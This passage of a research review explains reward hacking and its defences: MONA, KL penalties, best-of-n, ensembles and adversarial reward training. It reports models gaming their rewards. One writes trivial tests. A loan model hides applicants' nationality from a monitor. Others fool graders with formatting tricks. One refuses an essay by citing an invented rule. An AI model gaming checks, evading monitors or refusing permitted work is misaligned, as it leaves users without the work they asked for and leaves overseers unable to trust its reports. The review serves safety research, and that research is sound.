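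The other two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, with two steps per task. In the programming setting, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. On a task to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, MONA scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on separate tests that neither model had trained on. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

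In the loan setting, the model must summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the nationality along without alerting the monitor, and scored higher than is possible without that information. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

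In both settings, the two training methods used the same feedback. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first, so better supervision cannot explain MONA's advantage.

### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

This advantage disappears if the approval includes the later reward. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each task, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. Its training was still myopic, but the simulated result brought the flawed second-step reward back into the first-step score.

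An overseer should therefore rate a plan by whether it seems good, without checking how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of overseers. The safest asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. A less restrictive overseer, like the one in the main experiments, asks whether the action would help if the agent carried on. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and passes back the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

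Delegating the forecast can cause the same problem. If the overseer of the loan model relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the grid experiment and compared perfect approval with noisy, mistaken and learned versions. Heath found that learned approval reduced reward hacking once it was calibrated, but the agent then pursued the intended task less effectively. This fits the original result, though a grid with two boxes is weak evidence of how learned approval would work for language models.

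### The debate over myopic optimization

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their programming model sometimes wrote a long list of special cases, one for each test, instead of solving the problem. This did not increase its reward in the end, because the reward included a penalty for long code. They argue that single actions are easier to judge and usually do less damage, and that designers can choose steps small enough to evaluate. But nobody knows how small a safe step would be for a far more capable agent. Designers would also need a way to catch single-step hacks, perhaps a reward model trained to resist exploitation.

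A myopic agent also misses good strategies that surprise its overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Their proof assumes perfect optimization and measures success by the given reward.

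Richard Ngo, a coauthor of the decoupled approval paper, argued in 2020 that myopic training is much harder to carry out and has no clear safety benefit. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for who had won to train it by outcomes, but training it by approval would have required someone who knew the value of each move. Ngo also showed that any fixed set of approval scores matches the long-term values of actions under some ordinary reward function. The same kind of planning can therefore score well in both kinds of training, so an agent trained myopically may still make long-term plans. An overseer who could forecast a very capable agent's plans in enough detail to train it might also be open to manipulation by those plans.

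Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He argued that small errors in approval are much less likely to reward a catastrophe than small errors in a reward for outcomes. The MONA experiments offer limited support for this, because the same imperfect feedback produced cheating under ordinary training but not under MONA. However, the tasks were easy to oversee, so they did not test Ngo's harder case, in which the overseer must forecast the work of an agent more capable than any person. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the concern reasonable and offer no guarantee. An agent might still choose a single action that commits its future self to a plan, or reach a harmful result through steps that each looked best at the time.

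The agent can also fool the overseer more directly, because it still benefits from making each action look good. A commenter on the blog post expected such training to produce actions that impress the judges and accomplish nothing. The MONA team replied that an overseer might carelessly approve a click on the wrong link while an agent books a restaurant, but could then approve going back. The team expected weak agents to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. That answer is convincing for restaurant bookings, where mistakes are obvious and easy to undo.

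In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it. Researchers now routinely find cheating when they test AI agents, which makes the case for MONA somewhat stronger. But MONA would not remove a coding agent's incentive to write the expected answer into its program, because the agent can do that in a single step.

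## How well can a learned reward be protected from the model trained on it?

MONA can stop an agent from preparing a hack in advance, but within a single step the agent is only as safe as the reward for that step. For language models, this reward often comes from another neural network, and a model trained on it for long enough tends to find outputs that the network scores too highly.

### Reward models and overoptimization

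To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then train a network to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the standard version, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well.

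The reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores can be far off for answers unlike them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to supply the "gold" reward instead. They used it to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimized policies against those. The proxy reward from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

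In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with recent models. Their gold judge was the language model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to copy its scores. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got a 9 from the judge they were trained on, but their gold scores collapsed. Making these judges larger delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

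At least one policy trained against a small judge that reasoned before scoring learned to hack the gold judge as well, so the rising gold score only seemed to show that such judges had solved the problem. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, this policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The gold judge still scored these responses highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. A gold reward is therefore only a stand-in for the true reward, and most experiments on learned rewards rely on one.

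### What a KL penalty limits

The usual defense is to keep the policy close to a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning:

penalized reward = proxy reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own outputs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The reward model is most accurate on the kind of output the reference model produces, so a policy that stays close to the reference model should get reliable scores.

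Because the penalty is an average, it can miss large changes to rare outputs. Suppose the reference model produces some exploit with probability 0.000001, and the policy raises this to 0.01 while making everything else slightly less likely. The exploit is now 10,000 times more likely, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. But the exploit makes up only 1% of outputs, so it adds 0.092 nats to the penalty. The small decrease elsewhere subtracts 0.010, for a total of about 0.08 nats. A cap on the probability ratio, like a quantilizer's, is much stricter here. A cap of 100 would keep the exploit's probability at or below 0.0001, however high its reward.

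How far the policy moves from the reference model depends on β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and all ordinary outputs have the same score. If an exploit scores one point more, its probability rises from one in a million to about 2%. If it scores two points more, it makes up over 99% of outputs. With β = 1, a two-point lead would make the exploit only about seven times more likely, but a genuinely better answer with the same lead would gain just as little.

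*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose one output in a million is overrated by 1,000 points, and one in a billion by 1,000,000. Raising the probability of the first kind to 1% adds 10 points to the average proxy reward and 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Raising the probability of the second kind to 0.01% adds 100 points and only 0.001 nats. If this pattern holds for ever-larger errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while its true reward stays at its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a KL penalty does let the true reward improve.

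The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so their theorem is more useful as a warning about other rewards than as an explanation of current hacking. Liu and colleagues' judges could give at most 9 points, so their scores could not have heavy tails, but the policies still hacked the judges.

The problem can also lie in the reference model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, considered reference models that learn by imitating trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model can't predict with certainty what those people would do, so it assigns some probability to actions they would never take. A capable agent could bring about an unfamiliar situation and then behave badly with only a small KL penalty. A cap on probability ratios has a similar weakness, because the limit it sets on each action is a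 multiple of the probability the imitator assigned.

### Experiments with the penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward. Liu and colleagues checked this with their largest non-reasoning judge, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked the judge at every weight.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from the penalty, but gradient regularization worked better still. This method penalizes steepness, which is how much the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The researchers argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, so training should favor flatter regions. The table shows two of their tests. In the first, a language model compared the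 policy's answers with reference answers. In the second, the policy solved school math problems and a small language model graded its work.

| Training | Preferred to reference answers (3B model) | Math problems solved (1.5B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% |

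In the math test, policies trained without regularization fooled the grader with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though it had the correct answers. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for each model in the preference test and stopped training early, which may partly explain why the penalty did better there than in Liu and colleagues' long runs. A reward can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, and gradient regularization might then steer the policy into it.

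### Best-of-n and its remedies

Best-of-n draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and selects the one with the highest proxy reward. This caps how much more likely any output can become, whereas a KL penalty sets no such cap. An exploit with probability p appears among n samples with probability at most n × p, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. The formula in Khalaf and colleagues' analysis gives the same bound. If u is an output's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), which never exceeds n.

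Choosing the best of 100 samples therefore raises the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence is about 3.6 nats, more than 40 times that of the earlier example, where the exploit's probability reached 1%. So a policy with a small KL divergence can still make a rare exploit much more likely.

The cap does little against common errors, such as a preference for long answers, and it loosens as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested best-of-n on three reasoning benchmarks with up to 512 answers per question. It proposes pessimism, which means lowering the scores of unusual answers. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is larger on unusual answers, so their scores fall more. The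 table gives the share of selected answers that were correct.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With pessimism, n = 512 | Pessimism alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network helped on the other two benchmarks even though it trained only on GSM8K. On those two, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and pessimism moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

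Khalaf and colleagues instead propose hedging, which means limiting how strongly the proxy reward influences the choice. They proved that as the number of samples n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once, so a simple search can find the best n. Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favors higher scores. In one test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. But tuning either method this way requires a set of answers with known true rewards.

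Soft selection gave smaller gains in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation, with a robot model that proposed 75 movements at a time and a deliberately inaccurate simulator that chose among them. At a well-chosen setting, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the type of inaccuracy. In one case the share rose from 48.7% to 53.0%. No setting was best for every type. The paper also tested excluding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With one type of inaccuracy, unsafe movements still got through in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75.

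### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble makes exploitation harder by using several reward models. Designers can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation. Suppose three models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
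| Exploit of one model | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Exploit of all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores doesn't catch the exploit that only one model overrates, but taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement does. None of these methods catches the exploit that all three models overrate.

Two 2023 papers reached different conclusions about how well ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) found that using the ensemble's lowest score, or penalizing disagreement among its members, nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, both methods prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because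 all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This suggests that members need to differ substantially, which is hard to arrange when they all learn from the same preference data.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor predictor of the gold reward on ordinary answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between the two, using a pair of reward models. It was −0.05 on ordinary outputs, so a penalty on disagreement mostly added noise, and −0.70 on outputs designed to exploit one of the models.

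### Training a reward model against an attacker

This result suggested using disagreement to search for exploits. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, is a working version of the adversarial reward function that Amodei and colleagues had sketched in 2016. It trains an attacker, itself a language model, with this reward:

attacker's reward = target model's score − λ × second model's score

The formula applies only when the target model scores the output above the average for ordinary answers. Otherwise the attacker receives a much lower reward. λ is usually above 1, which pushes the attacker toward outputs that the second model scores very low. The researchers keep the outputs with unusually high disagreement and pair each with a good ordinary answer, labeling the attacker's output as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch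 and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The attack succeeded against three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model preferred the worse answer in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27B model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. The attack found these models' flaws without being given them in advance: Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation.

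Policies trained against the retrained reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models. In tests with a gold reward, though, the best result during training was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacker's outputs were too similar.

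In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models against several kinds of attack at once, including typing errors, word swaps and inserted sentences. This reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 62.7% for typing-error attacks, but only from 99.3% to 97.0% for attacks that swap in plausible words. These attacks could make up to 512 rounds of edits, and they needed more of them to succeed against the hardened models. Policies trained on the hardened reward models also drifted less from their reference model. A language-model judge slightly preferred their answers to those of policies trained on an ordinary reward model, by 46.3% to 42.6% in one comparison.

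### Updating the reward model during training

Adv-RM finishes repairing the reward model before the policy trains on it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) instead updates both models at every step, so the policy never trains against a fixed reward model for long. The method is designed for math problems with known answers. A rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the policy's outputs, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher. The checker suits this role because 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct, although it rejects over a third of correct solutions, often because of their format.

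Llama 3.2 1B averaged 38.5% accuracy on five math benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training on a fixed reward model reduced this to 24.8%, even with a small KL penalty, while Cooper raised it to 42.7%. Cooper prevented the collapse, but designers already had a checker for these tasks that was hard to hack and worked almost as well, reaching 42.2% when used alone. Without such a checker, something else would have to supply reliably correct examples.

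Cooper also has no attacker. Its wrong examples are altered copies of correct solutions, so they may not resemble the exploits a policy would discover. Adv-RM searches for exploits, but only those on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any output that both score too highly. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another, especially when one kind edited existing text and the other inserted sentences.

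When Adv-RM's attack stops working, that shows only that this attacker can no longer find exploits. The attacker started from Llama 3.1 8B, as did the policies later trained on the repaired reward, so the experiments did not test a policy stronger than the attacker. Even a model of that size can find much more with longer training. The policy that learned to invent rules against writing essays also started from Llama 3.1 8B, and it fooled a far larger judge. In those experiments, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked, which an attacker that stopped after a few hundred steps might have missed.
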